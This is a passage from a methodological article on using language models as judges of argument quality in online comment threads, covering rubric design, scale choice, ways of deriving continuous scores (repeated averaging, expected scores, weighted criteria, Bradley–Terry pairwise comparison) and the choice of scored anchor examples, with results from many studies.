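| GPT-5.2, revised prompt | 68.7% | 0.708 | −0.03 |

Kleiman and colleagues credit the revised prompt with 89% of the improvement in quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, and the newer model with 11%. But the revised prompt raised the rate of exact matches by only 7.9 percentage points, while the move to GPT-5.2 raised it by another 18.4, or 70% of the total gain. The prompt corrected a tendency to score too high, and the newer models then turned near misses into exact matches. With the revised prompt, all three models came within one level of the human score about 90%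 of the time. Nobody ran GPT-5.2 with the original prompt, so it may have needed less correction than GPT-4o-mini did.

The human coders often disagreed about the top level here too. When at least one of them gave a 4, they were unanimous only 37% of the time. One student wrote that the change of shape is too fast and small to see. The human coders took this as an answer to the objection that nobody had observed the change, while the model scored it as only a claim. The researchers later conceded that the model may have followed the rubric more closely than they had.

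One of the five principles fits comments poorly. A student who has been asked for evidence and reasoning can fairly lose marks for omitting them, but commenters routinely leave their claim or its link to the evidence unstated. A rubric for comments can let the judge fill in an obvious claim or link but forbid it from inventing a reason.

Raters agree more easily on a scale with fewer points. For research reports written by AI systems, *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that judges agreed with people about 20 percentage points more often when they marked each criterion as met or not met than when they could also give partial credit. Some of that gain arises because raters with fewer options match more often by chance. A yes-or-no scale also can't distinguish comment A, which has one relevant fact, from a comment that makes a complete case.

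Longer descriptions also have limits. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), more detailed instructions made scores steadier across different wordings of the prompt but barely improved the model judges' ability to tell texts apart. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying a rubric without human ratings made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A revised rubric therefore needs testing on comments that people have scored.

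### How much of the thread to show

Liu's prompt included the speech but not the rest of the debate, so it left out any objection the speaker was answering. This may have added to the confusion over counterarguments. The chat study gave the judge the policy under discussion and every earlier message, but had it score only the last message in the chat.

To score a thread of 100 comments with every earlier comment included in each prompt, the judge has to read 4,950 earlier comments, counting repeats. It reads at most 99 if each prompt includes only the comment that the writer is answering, but it can then miss an objection from further up the thread. With either approach, the judge may credit a comment with reasons that someone else gave. A workable compromise for a news site is to show the proposal or a summary of the article, plus the chain of replies that leads to the comment.

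### Asking for a reason first

Because a language model writes one token at a time, a reason can influence the score only if it comes before the score. In the sample prompt for the car proposal, the model was told to give the number and then the explanation, so it could only justify a score it had already given. Under Liu's prompt, the model had to write two to four sentences citing the scale descriptions and then give the score. The order matters less for models that work through a problem before they answer.

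Written reasons also help people find faults in the rubric. Liu used them to work out why the models disagreed about counterarguments. In a hand check of 50 responses, every score matched the reason given for it, though that doesn't prove the reason produced the score. Asking for reasons makes each response longer and more expensive. Neither Liu nor Kleiman and colleagues ran the same prompt without asking for reasons, so their results don't show how much accuracy the reasons add.

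### Comments without an argument

Many comments only thank someone, make a joke or ask the moderator a question. Scoring these comments 0 lowers averages. A person who posts three comments that score 2 and two that say "thanks" averages 1.2 if the thanks score 0, or 2 if the rubric leaves them out. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, messages that failed the relevance check got an empty score, which excluded more than a fifth of the 10,486 messages.

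It helps to make relevance a separate question. ArguAgent instead put irrelevant answers at the bottom of its scale, and most of GPT-5.2's largest errors were answers that people had scored 0 but in which the model identified a claim. The risk of a separate question is that one wrong judgment about relevance removes a comment altogether, which is most likely to happen to sarcastic or indirect comments such as C.

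Individual criteria also need a "not applicable" option, because the first person to comment may have nobody to answer. In the version of the DQI that Shizgal and colleagues used, respect for counterarguments does not apply if nobody has raised one and the speaker does not anticipate one. The chat study gave a 0 in that situation, so the same opening comment would score differently under the two rubrics.

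### A worked rubric

This rubric for the car proposal combines these choices. The judge receives each of the two criteria in a separate call, along with the general instructions.

> **General instructions**
>
> You will see a proposal, the chain of replies leading to a comment, and the comment itself. Score only the comment, and use the rest to understand it. Score what the writer means, even if the writer uses a question or sarcasm. You may fill in an obvious claim or link, but never a reason. Ignore length, politeness and whether you agree.
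>
> First decide whether the comment takes a position on the proposal or on something another person has said about it. If it does not, answer "not applicable" and stop. Otherwise, write one or two sentences that quote the words your score depends on, and then give the score. If you cannot decide between two scores, choose the lower one.
>
> **Criterion 1: Reasons**
>
> How well do the comment's reasons support its claim?
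>
> - 0: The comment gives no reason. Repeating or expanding on a claim is not a reason.
> - 1: The comment gives a reason, but it is too vague to check or has no bearing on the claim.
> - 2: The comment gives at least one specific, relevant reason, but a fair reader would need more before accepting the claim.
> - 3: The comment gives enough specific, relevant reasons for a fair reader to accept the claim.
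>
> **Criterion 2: Response to other views**
>
> Does the comment answer a view that conflicts with its claim? The view may come from the proposal, from another person or from the writer ("some will say"). The comment does not have to name anyone who holds it.
>
> - 0: The comment ignores conflicting views.
> - 1: The comment mentions a conflicting view but gives no specific reason against it.
> - 2: The comment gives a specific reason against a conflicting view.
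> - Not applicable: Nobody has expressed a conflicting view, and the writer does not anticipate one.

Telling judges to choose the lower score makes them more consistent, but it can also make them harsh. Liu's prompt had the same rule, and the panel gave 20.5% of speeches a 0 for justification, while Liu gave a 0 to 1.5% and the collaborator to 10.5%.

Applied to the three invented comments, the rubric gives these scores.

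| | A (Mill Street) | B ("experts agree") | C (ambulances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons (0 to 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Response to other views (0 to 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both comments get the same scores for reasons as they did for cogency, on the same grounds. On the second criterion, comment A gets a 0 because it ignores the case for the closure. Comment B gets a 1 because it mentions two worries but gives no specific reason against either. Its length and courtesy don't raise its score.

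Comment C should get a 3 for reasons only if the judge can see the proposal. Without it, the judge couldn't check the exemption for ambulances and should give C a 2. A comment that said only "Ban cars now!" would get a 0 for reasons, while "Thanks, interesting thread" would not be scored.

Nobody has tested this rubric, and it has at least two weak points. The exemption in comment C counts under both criteria, so a site that added the scores would reward it twice. Whether a comment earns a 2 or a 3 for reasons also depends on what a "fair reader" would accept, and the shopkeeper who thinks Mill Street settles the matter would give comment A a 3.

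## How a judgement becomes a continuous score

The worked rubric gives each comment one of four scores for its reasons. In a thread of 200 comments, at least one of those scores must go to 50 or more comments, and a site cannot use the score to rank those comments. A continuous score, which can take many values between, say, 0 and 1, would separate them. The five main ways to get one from a language model all produce decimals, but it is hard to make sure that the decimals carry information about the comment.

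### Ordinal and interval scales

The rubric's scores form an ordinal scale, which means that they rank comments from worse to better, but the steps between scores may differ in size. Going from 1 to 2 takes a specific reason instead of a vague one, while going from 2 to 3 takes enough reasons to convince a fair reader. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, every step is the same size.

The difference matters when someone averages the scores. Suppose a judge scores one comment 1 and then 3, and scores another comment 2 both times, so both average 2. If the rubric's author had numbered the top level 5 instead of 3, the levels would be in the same order, but the first comment would average 3 while the second still averaged 2. How far an average can be trusted therefore depends on how safely we can assume that the steps between levels are equal.

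Ratios between scores are meaningful only if the scale has equal steps and a zero that means "none". A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Similarly, a comment that scores 0.8 is not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 0.4. Converting those scores from a 0 to 1 scale to a 1 to 5 scale gives 4.2 and 2.6, and the first is only about 1.6 times the second.

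### From yes-or-no votes to scores

Earlier classifiers already learned from continuous scores. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, collected 6,257 short arguments for IBM's research on debating software. For each argument, 15 to 17 crowd workers said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, and the share who said yes became its score.

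Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, asked the same question about 30,497 arguments, with ten voters for each. They chose yes-or-no votes because a number that someone picks directly also reflects how that person interprets the scale. They then compared two ways of turning the votes into a score from 0 to 1.

One is a weighted average, in which a vote counts for more if the voter tends to agree with other voters:

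score = (sum of the yes voters' reliabilities) / (sum of all voters' reliabilities)

If three people with a reliability of 0.2 say yes and two with a reliability of 0.1 say no, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The unweighted share of yes votes would be 0.6. The other method, MACE, is a statistical model that assumes each argument is either good or bad and estimates the probability that it is good.

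The two methods produced very different distributions from the same votes. Weighted averages spread gradually across the scale, with most arguments towards the top because most votes were yes, while MACE scores clustered near 0 and 1. When the methods disagreed about which of two arguments was better, a new group of crowd workers agreed with MACE 55% of the time. But large gaps were more reliable with the weighted average. When two scores differed by more than 0.75, the workers always preferred the argument with the higher weighted average, but they preferred the one with the higher MACE score 88% of the time. Gaps that large occurred in under 1% of pairs with the weighted average and 19.5% with MACE. Gretz and colleagues prefer the weighted average because they regard quality as a matter of degree.

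The votes are noisy, so the scores from both methods are noisy too. When the researchers split each argument's ten votes into two sets of five, the scores from the two sets correlated at only 0.42.

The choice of formula also affects any classifier trained on the scores. Zelch, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater*, rebuilt IBM's classifier after the company withdrew it, and tested two versions on 1,133 sentences from debate websites. The version trained on MACE scores rated all but one sentence lower than IBM's original did, by an average of 0.34. The version trained on weighted averages was typically within 0.07 of the original. Yet both versions ranked the sentences much as the original did, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.90. The choice of formula would therefore matter much more for a fixed cut-off than for a ranking.

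### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a continuous score from a language model is to ask for a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. This takes one call per comment and no calculation, but the model uses only a few of the available numbers.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 100. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than 92, and the models rarely gave a score of 60 or below. In *CBEval* (2024), models graded 1,000 student essays on the same scale. The grades clustered on multiples of 5, and the most common was 65. So a 100-point scale may in practice distinguish only eight or ten levels.

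Later models still overuse certain scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. All 15 of the Haiku marks that the researchers compared with examiners' marks were either 3.5 or 7.5, while one examiner's marks ranged from 4 to 10. Haiku's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the detail was lost when Haiku converted its analysis into a mark.

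The range also affects the score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers to benchmark questions on 13 numerical ranges, changing nothing else in the prompt. They then converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. Across the other 12 ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 score for the same answer by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding to the nearest whole number on a 0–5 scale can move a score by at most 10 points, so rounding alone doesn't explain these differences.

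| Share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from the 0–5 result | 0–1 range | 0–100 range |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Difficult user requests (Arena-Hard) | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Following detailed instructions (IFEval) | 28.1% | 24.2% |

Across all the ranges, scores changed more often on tasks that call for judgement (19.9%) than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%). Grading comments is closer to a judgement task.

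GPT-5-mini's scores changed with the range because the model kept to a familiar round number when the top of the scale moved. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, which no site would use, it gave a score of 7.0, equivalent to 80 out of 100, in 58.5% of cases. On the 0–5 scale, it had given the top score in 78.9% of cases. Telling the model to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the problem. On the instruction-following test, the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points out of 100 fell from 92.9% to 54.3%.

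Stronger models were generally less sensitive to the score range. When Kim and colleagues compared the 0–5 range with one from 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, against 99.1% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test prompts with detailed rubrics, which might steady the scores further by defining each number.

Researchers disagree about the best range. Across six benchmarks, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' scores matched people's most closely on a 0–5 scale and least closely on 0–10. Stureborg and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 did best on a 1–10 scale, but they measured whether the model ranked texts in the same order as people did, not whether the scores matched, and a scale with more points leaves fewer ties. Neither study used comments. The newer evidence favours a short scale, which also lets the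 rubric describe every point, but a continuous score then needs another source for its decimals.

### Averaging repeated scores

One source of decimals is repetition. A researcher runs the same prompt n times and takes the mean:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ) / n

The average of ten runs on a scale from 1 to 5 can take 41 different values, from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. The temperature must be above 0, or the runs will hardly differ.

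Suppose that, for a particular comment, the judge has a probability of 0.1 of giving a 2, 0.5 of giving a 3 and 0.4 of giving a 4. The average over many runs approaches 3.3. The standard deviation of the scores, their typical distance from the mean, is 0.64. Dividing that by the square root of the number of runs gives the typical error of the average, which is 0.20 for ten runs and 0.10 for 40. The second decimal place of a ten-run average is therefore mostly noise. A researcher would need more than 300 runs of each comment to reliably tell apart two comments with this standard deviation whose long-run averages differ by 0.1.

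Stureborg and colleagues tested averaging with GPT-4 on news summaries. The table shows the Kendall correlation with expert ratings, which compares how many pairs of texts two sets of scores rank in the same order with how many they rank in opposite orders.

| Scale | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

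Averaging repeated runs helped only on the shortest scale, where it broke the most ties. The single runs used a temperature of 0 and the repeated runs used 1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. The researchers suspect that the higher temperature caused the losses on the longer scales.

Averaging also multiplies the cost, and it removes only random variation. If a judge overrates polite comments like B, it will do so in every run, and the average will be a finer-grained score that is still too high.

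### The expected score

Repeated runs estimate probabilities that the model has already calculated. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed using the probabilities directly. Their method, usually written G-Eval, multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + ... + p(sₙ) × sₙ

In the example above, this gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.3, the same value that the average approaches, but it takes only one call. Subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the length of the scale converts this to (3.3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.575 on a 0–1 scale. If the model assigns some probability to tokens that are not scores, the software leaves those out and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

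Liu and colleagues had two reasons for the method. On some tasks, one score dominated, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the results hardly varied. The models also tended to return whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many ties. The researchers tested the method on news summaries and measured how well its scores correlated with human ratings.

| | Spearman, most likely score | Spearman, expected score | Kendall, most likely score | Kendall, expected score |
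|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

Using the expected score clearly improved the Spearman correlation for GPT-3.5, but the other gains were small or absent. GPT-4's Kendall correlation was lower with the expected score. The researchers attribute this to ties, which they say inflate the Kendall correlation for whole-number scores. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 runs. Their GPT-4 results therefore show the effect of averaging scores over repeated runs.

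The same obstacle remains for any model whose provider hides the probabilities. The method also works best when each score is a single token. A number such as 0.85 usually takes several tokens, so the software would have to combine the probabilities of every token sequence that forms a valid score.

The probabilities can understate the judge's uncertainty if it explains itself before scoring. G-Eval does not have this problem because it asks for the score alone. But Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that ChatGPT's ratings were consistently closer to people's when it was asked to explain them than when it was asked for only a number. Once a judge has written that comment A "cites one street and generalises to the whole centre", it may be almost certain to give a 2, and the expected score will be close to a whole number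 again. Averaging several complete runs avoids this, because each run can produce a different explanation.

Averaging and the expected score can also hide a split between high and low scores. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of understanding the sarcasm in comment C and giving the comment a 3 for its reasons, and a 40% chance of taking it literally and giving it a 0. The expected score is 1.8, which is wrong on either reading. A comment the judge consistently considers middling could get the same 1.8. Keeping the individual probabilities or scores alongside the average would let a moderator see which comments need a second look.

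### Combining criteria with weights

Decimals can also come from adding up several criteria. If r₁ to rₖ are a comment's scores on k criteria and w₁ to wₖ are weights, then:

score = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + ... + wₖ × rₖ

Theory doesn't settle the weights, so *AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) bases them on the opinions of ordinary readers. It scores comments with 20 adapters rather than a prompted judge. The adapters are small sets of extra parameters added to an existing language model, and each rates one feature of a comment, such as justification or sarcasm, from 0 (clearly absent) to 3 (clearly present). They learned from about 13,000 German Facebook comments that trained coders had labelled.

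For each of 1,742 comments, nine crowd workers also judged whether it enriched the discussion, and the majority decided. Each feature's weight is the Pearson correlation between the coders' ratings for it and these majority votes. Solution proposals got the largest weight (0.395), followed by justification (0.290). Sarcasm got the most negative weight (−0.152).

With these weights, the lowest possible sum is −1.67 and the highest is 4.99. A final step stretches this range to run from 0 to 5:

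AQuA score = 5 × (sum + 1.67) / (4.99 + 1.67)

The table applies the formula to the three invented comments. The ratings are hand-assigned, not the adapters' output, and for simplicity each is either 0 or 3. The ten features not shown in the table are all rated 0.

| Feature | Weight | A (Mill Street) | B ("experts agree") | C (ambulances) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution proposal | 0.395 | 0 | 0 or 3 | 0 |
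| Justification | 0.290 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Relevance | 0.209 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Factual claim | 0.183 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Additional knowledge | 0.147 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Respect | 0.007 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reference to other comments' content | −0.028 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reference to other users | −0.038 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Opinion | −0.111 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sarcasm | −0.152 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.15 | 1.54 or 2.72 | 1.83 |
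| AQuA score (0 to 5) | | 2.9 | 2.4 or 3.3 | 2.6 |

B ranks first if its closing line, which encourages the council to proceed, counts as proposing a solution, and last if it doesn't. B also gets full marks for justification, because that feature records only whether a statement has a justification, not how good it is.

Some of the weights are based on very few comments. References to other users' personal characteristics have a weight of 0.211, the third largest, but only one of the comments with both kinds of labels contained such a reference. Behrendt and colleagues call the weight surprising, since theories of deliberation value engagement with people's positions, not their personal traits. Discrimination has a slightly positive weight (0.029), based on eight comments.

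Correlations also produce odd weights, even with plenty of data. A rare feature tends to have a low correlation even if it matters a lot when it appears. For example, insults appeared in only 70 of the 1,740 comments rated for them, and their weight is −0.059, so the most insulting comment possible loses 0.13 points out of 5. Each correlation is also calculated separately, so if two features usually occur together, the same effect can be counted twice.

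The 0–5 scale can mislead. A comment with none of the 20 features scores 1.25, not 0, because a 0 requires the maximum on every negative feature. The middle of the scale has no special meaning either. When Behrendt and colleagues used AQuA to identify constructive comments on English-language news articles, the best cut-off was 2.3. It gave an F1 score of 0.82, but they chose and tested it on the same comments.

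A prompted judge could replace the adapters, scoring each criterion for use in the same formula. The weights would need recalculating because the judge might, for example, recognise sarcasm more reliably than AQuA's adapter, which had an F1 score of only 0.48 for sarcasm.

### Comparing comments in pairs

In the last method, the judge chooses the better of two arguments instead of giving each a number, and a statistical model turns the choices into scores. People find choosing easier than rating. When Toledo and colleagues had crowd workers vote on single arguments, the average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.10. It was 0.42 when workers chose between two arguments. Part of the gain comes from how the researchers selected the pairs, since they used only arguments whose earlier scores differed by at least 0.2.

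There is also some evidence that such choices track good reasoning. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of written solutions to reasoning problems and asked which team had justified its answer better. When one answer was more accurate than the other, novices chose the justification for the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%, while guessing would give 50%. However, as Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge, choosing between two texts makes raters combine every aspect of quality into one decision. Asking about a single criterion avoids this.

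The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each comment i a positive strength, γᵢ, and assumes that the probability of i beating j is:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Two comments of equal strength each win half the time. If one is three times as strong as the other, it wins 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the time.

Suppose that 15 judges compare each pair of the invented comments on cogency, with these results:

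| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| C against A | 10 to 5 |
| A against B | 10 to 5 |
| C against B | 12 to 3 |

Rearranging the formula shows that the ratio of two strengths equals the ratio of wins, so γ_A/γ_B is 10/5, or 2, and γ_C/γ_A is also 2. Only the ratios matter, so setting B's strength at 1 makes A's 2 and C's 4. The model then predicts that C should beat B with a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, which matches C's 12 wins out of 15 against B.

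Real results rarely fit so neatly. Software then looks for the strengths that make all the results together as probable as possible. A standard procedure starts with any positive values and repeatedly replaces each strength with:

γᵢ = (total wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of nᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ))

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. The procedure stops when the values no longer change. In the example, C has 22 wins, and the sum is 15/(4 + 2) + 15/(4 + 1) = 5.5. C's updated strength is 22/5.5 = 4, the same as before.

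One can rescale the strengths linearly so that the weakest comment scores 0 and the strongest scores 1, which gives A a score of 0.33. Taking logarithms before rescaling gives A 0.5. The logarithmic scores are easier to justify as an interval scale, because equal distances between comments always mean equal odds of winning, though only to the extent that the model fits. A comment with twice the strength of another has two-to-one odds of beating it, which doesn't mean that its argument is twice as good.

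Bradley–Terry scores are relative to the comments in the comparison. The best comment in a thread of poor ones still gets a 1, so a site cannot use these scores to compare threads unless some comments appear in both sets. The model also cannot assign a finite strength to a comment that wins every comparison, or represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles seem to be uncommon. Toledo and colleagues found a consistent order in 96.2% of 892 groups of three arguments, although these came from the same selected pairs.

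The biggest practical drawback is the number of comparisons. Covering every pair among n comments takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 comments and 499,500 for 1,000. Marcoci and colleagues reduced the number by placing texts one by one in a search tree, where each result determines which text the new one is compared with next. Placing a text among 1,000 others this way takes about ten comparisons. They report little loss of accuracy.

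*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* applied the Bradley–Terry model to choices made by 12 open-weight models. The 1,271 arguments, on 20 topics, came from a debate website. Crowd workers had already made 13,952 comparisons, about 22 per argument, on each of the three main dimensions of argument quality. Each model judged the same pairs three times, answering "A", "B" or "Tie", and the majority answer counted. The researchers entered each tie as two comparisons, one won by each argument.

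Llama-70B performed best, with three clear-cut examples per topic in its prompt. The table compares its results with those of two simple baselines, averaged over the three dimensions.

| | Agreement with people | Reported kappa | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B with examples | 52.9% | 0.493 | 0.473 | 0.477 | 0.327 |
| Always answering "A" | about 47% | about 0.43 | 0.103 | 0.121 | 0.081 |
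| Random answers | 35.8% | 0.286 | −0.021 | −0.014 | −0.009 |

The kappa of 0.493 is less impressive when compared with the baselines. Always answering "A" does nearly as well as the best model, and random answers reach 0.286. Random answers should have an ordinary Cohen's kappa of about 0, so the 0.493 is not comparable with kappas from other studies. The correlations between the models' Bradley–Terry scores and people's are more informative, because neither baseline gets far above 0 on them. They also show that the scores of two models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, had almost no relation to people's, although these models agreed with people on roughly 40% of pairs, largely by favouring "B".

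Llama-70B's correlations of 0.327 to 0.477 are moderate, but only one crowd worker judged each pair. Some of those choices must be careless or idiosyncratic, and even a perfect judge would disagree with them. Without a second worker's judgements of the same pairs, nobody can tell how high a correlation was possible. The study also tested no frontier model, and its best performer dates from 2024, so its figures may well understate what current models can do.

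## Scored examples in the prompt

A rubric can describe every point on its scale and still be ambiguous. The worked rubric, for example, leaves unclear how demanding its "fair reader" is. An anchor example, which is a comment included in the prompt with its score, gives the judge a case to compare with.

### What an example can show

Comment A could appear in the prompt like this:

> **Comment:** Bad idea. They trialled this on Mill Street and shop visits fell 12%. Now they want to do it to the whole centre?
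>
> **Explanation:** "Shop visits fell 12%" is specific and relevant, but it comes from one street, and a fair reader would want to know about the rest of the centre.
>
> **Reasons:** 2

This example shows the output format, an explanation followed by a whole number. It also shows what the criterion means, because a local figure counts as a reason and a blunt tone doesn't lower the score. Finally, it shows where one good fact falls on the scale, at 2 rather than 3.

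Capable models rarely need examples to follow the output format. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models for scores in a fixed format without showing any examples. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a usable score every time. With the small model Llama-3.2-3B, at least one call failed to return a usable score in 27% of the sets of three calls.

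Examples that show what a criterion means can make a model's scoring much more accurate. Takahashi, Onuorah and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Human–AI Collaborative Scoring of Written Arguments*, had GPT-4o classify 200 pairs of statements from essays by 10- and 11-year-olds. The model had to decide, for instance, whether one statement made another more believable ("acceptability support") or showed why it mattered ("relevance support"). When a few-shot prompt replaced general instructions, the model's F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.72 for relevance support and from 0.76 to 0.95 for acceptability support.

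The examples don't account for all of the gain. The few-shot prompt also had fuller definitions, such as a rule that relevance support answers the question "Why care?", and Takahashi and colleagues attribute much of the gain to these. They added the definitions after seeing which categories the model confused, apparently on the same 200 pairs, so the gain on new essays might be smaller.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that examples affect how a judge uses the scale. Three open-weight models rated 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam on four criteria, each from 0 to 2. Without examples, the standard deviation of the models' scores was about a third of that of people's scores. With up to three human-rated examples for each language and criterion, it rose to 62% of the human figure. The researchers picked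 examples from different scale points in turn, so the prompts included more than one level.

An instruction can also tell the judge how to use the scale. *ARGORA* (2026), a system in which several language models argue over a question, instructs its judge to give 0.5 to an argument that adequately meets the criteria and to expect most scores between 0.30 and 0.70. *ARGORA* reports that models had often scored arguments at 0.8 or above regardless of quality. The instruction is easy to add, but it relies on most arguments being adequate. In a thread full of slogans, a judge following it might overrate most of the comments.

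### How many examples

More examples do not reliably help. Dhole and colleagues also tried adding five examples to the single prompt that GPT-4o used for all 15 dimensions. The table shows agreement with experts (alpha) on overall quality for three different orders of the dimensions.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
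| Five examples | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The examples made the result depend less on the order of the dimensions, but they did not bring it closer to the experts' ratings.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared using three examples in the prompt with using five, on GPT-5. The texts were summaries of public opinion on questions such as tipping and tariffs, not comments. Each human rater first wrote an opinion and then judged a summary from that point of view. The study also trained a small language model on 3,600 of these human assessments. The table shows the Pearson correlation between model and human ratings on 900 other assessments.

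| | Represents the rater's opinion | Informative | Neutral | Suitable for policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, three examples | 0.398 | 0.143 | 0.245 | 0.360 |
| GPT-5, five examples | 0.422 | 0.116 | 0.226 | 0.319 |
| Trained judge | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.492 | 0.416 |

Going from three examples to five slightly improved results on one criterion and slightly worsened them on the other three. The trained judge did better throughout, but it was tested on the same questions it had trained on. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its Spearman correlations fell from between 0.38 and 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.23. The researchers did not try few-shot GPT-5 on the new questions, so it is unclear which method would be better for unfamiliar topics, which matters for a news site because its topics change daily.

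For the worked rubric, four examples per criterion would be enough to show each point on the reasons scale once. Each example lengthens every call, particularly if it needs the proposal or an earlier comment for context.

### Which comments to choose

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested examples from different parts of the scale. Each of their 1,753 test items had a question for an AI system and four answers, one of which was correct or clearly best. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 and passed an item only if it gave the best answer the highest score, with no ties.

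The prompt included one or two randomly chosen reference examples with their scores. The "high" version used a good answer to another question of the same kind, the "low" version used a bad one, and a third version used one of each. A fourth took its example from a different category, such as mathematics instead of safety.

| Reference example | Items passed, one call per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
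| High | 72.4% |
| Low | 73.8% |
| Different category | 72.4% |

The paired version also gained one or two percentage points. The baseline's margin of error is about two points, so these results don't establish that low examples are better than high ones. When the researchers averaged eight calls per answer, the gain disappeared, with pass rates of 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a low one. Adding one sentence about what to look for in each category helped more, raising the pass rate to 74.7% with one call and 83.6% with eight.

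This test provides little evidence about whether examples fix the scale. The same reference example accompanied all four answers to a question, so a shift in every score would usually leave the pass rate unchanged.

The result for different categories suggests that an example need not match the text's subject. A site that scores comments can reuse examples from mixed topics, which keeps the standard the same from thread to thread. Examples from the same thread can show which facts are relevant, but the judge may credit a new comment with a fact that appears only in an example. Some criteria, such as stance in *Beyond Polarization*, still need examples on the same subject, because support for one proposal looks different from support for another.

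The difficulty of the examples also matters. Few raters would dispute the clear-cut examples in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, but these examples don't show how large a difference must be before one argument counts as better. The table shows how two small models' answers changed when they compared the same pairs with and without examples.

| | Cogency, no examples | Cogency, examples | Effectiveness, no examples | Effectiveness, examples |
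|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B: "Tie" | 22% | 2% | 12% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B: "Tie" | 81% | 1% | 55% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B: "A" | 9% | 4% | 30% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B: "B" | 10% | 95% | 15% | 13% |

With examples in its prompt, Mistral-7B chose "B" for almost every pair on one dimension and "A" for most pairs on another. That pattern can't reflect the arguments, so the model had not become better at detecting small differences. Llama-70B, the best model in the study, also had examples in its prompt, so examples don't always cause this problem.

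When a judge scores single comments, examples of a clear 0 and a clear 3 don't clarify the boundary between 1 and 2. A better set would include two comments close to that boundary, one on each side, with a sentence explaining what separates them. But raters disagree most about such comments, so someone has to settle their scores first.

### Who scored the examples

A single score from a large collection can be a poor anchor. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) points out two almost equivalent arguments in the larger of IBM's crowd-rated collections. One, scored 0.42, says that capital punishment is against God's will, and the other, scored 1.0, says that only God decides who lives and dies. Depending on which was chosen as the anchor, a judge would be shown nearly the same argument as either mediocre or perfect. To reduce this noise, the researchers matched each new argument with several equivalent ones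 and averaged their scores. Someone choosing anchors can do the same, or have several people discuss each candidate and agree on a score.

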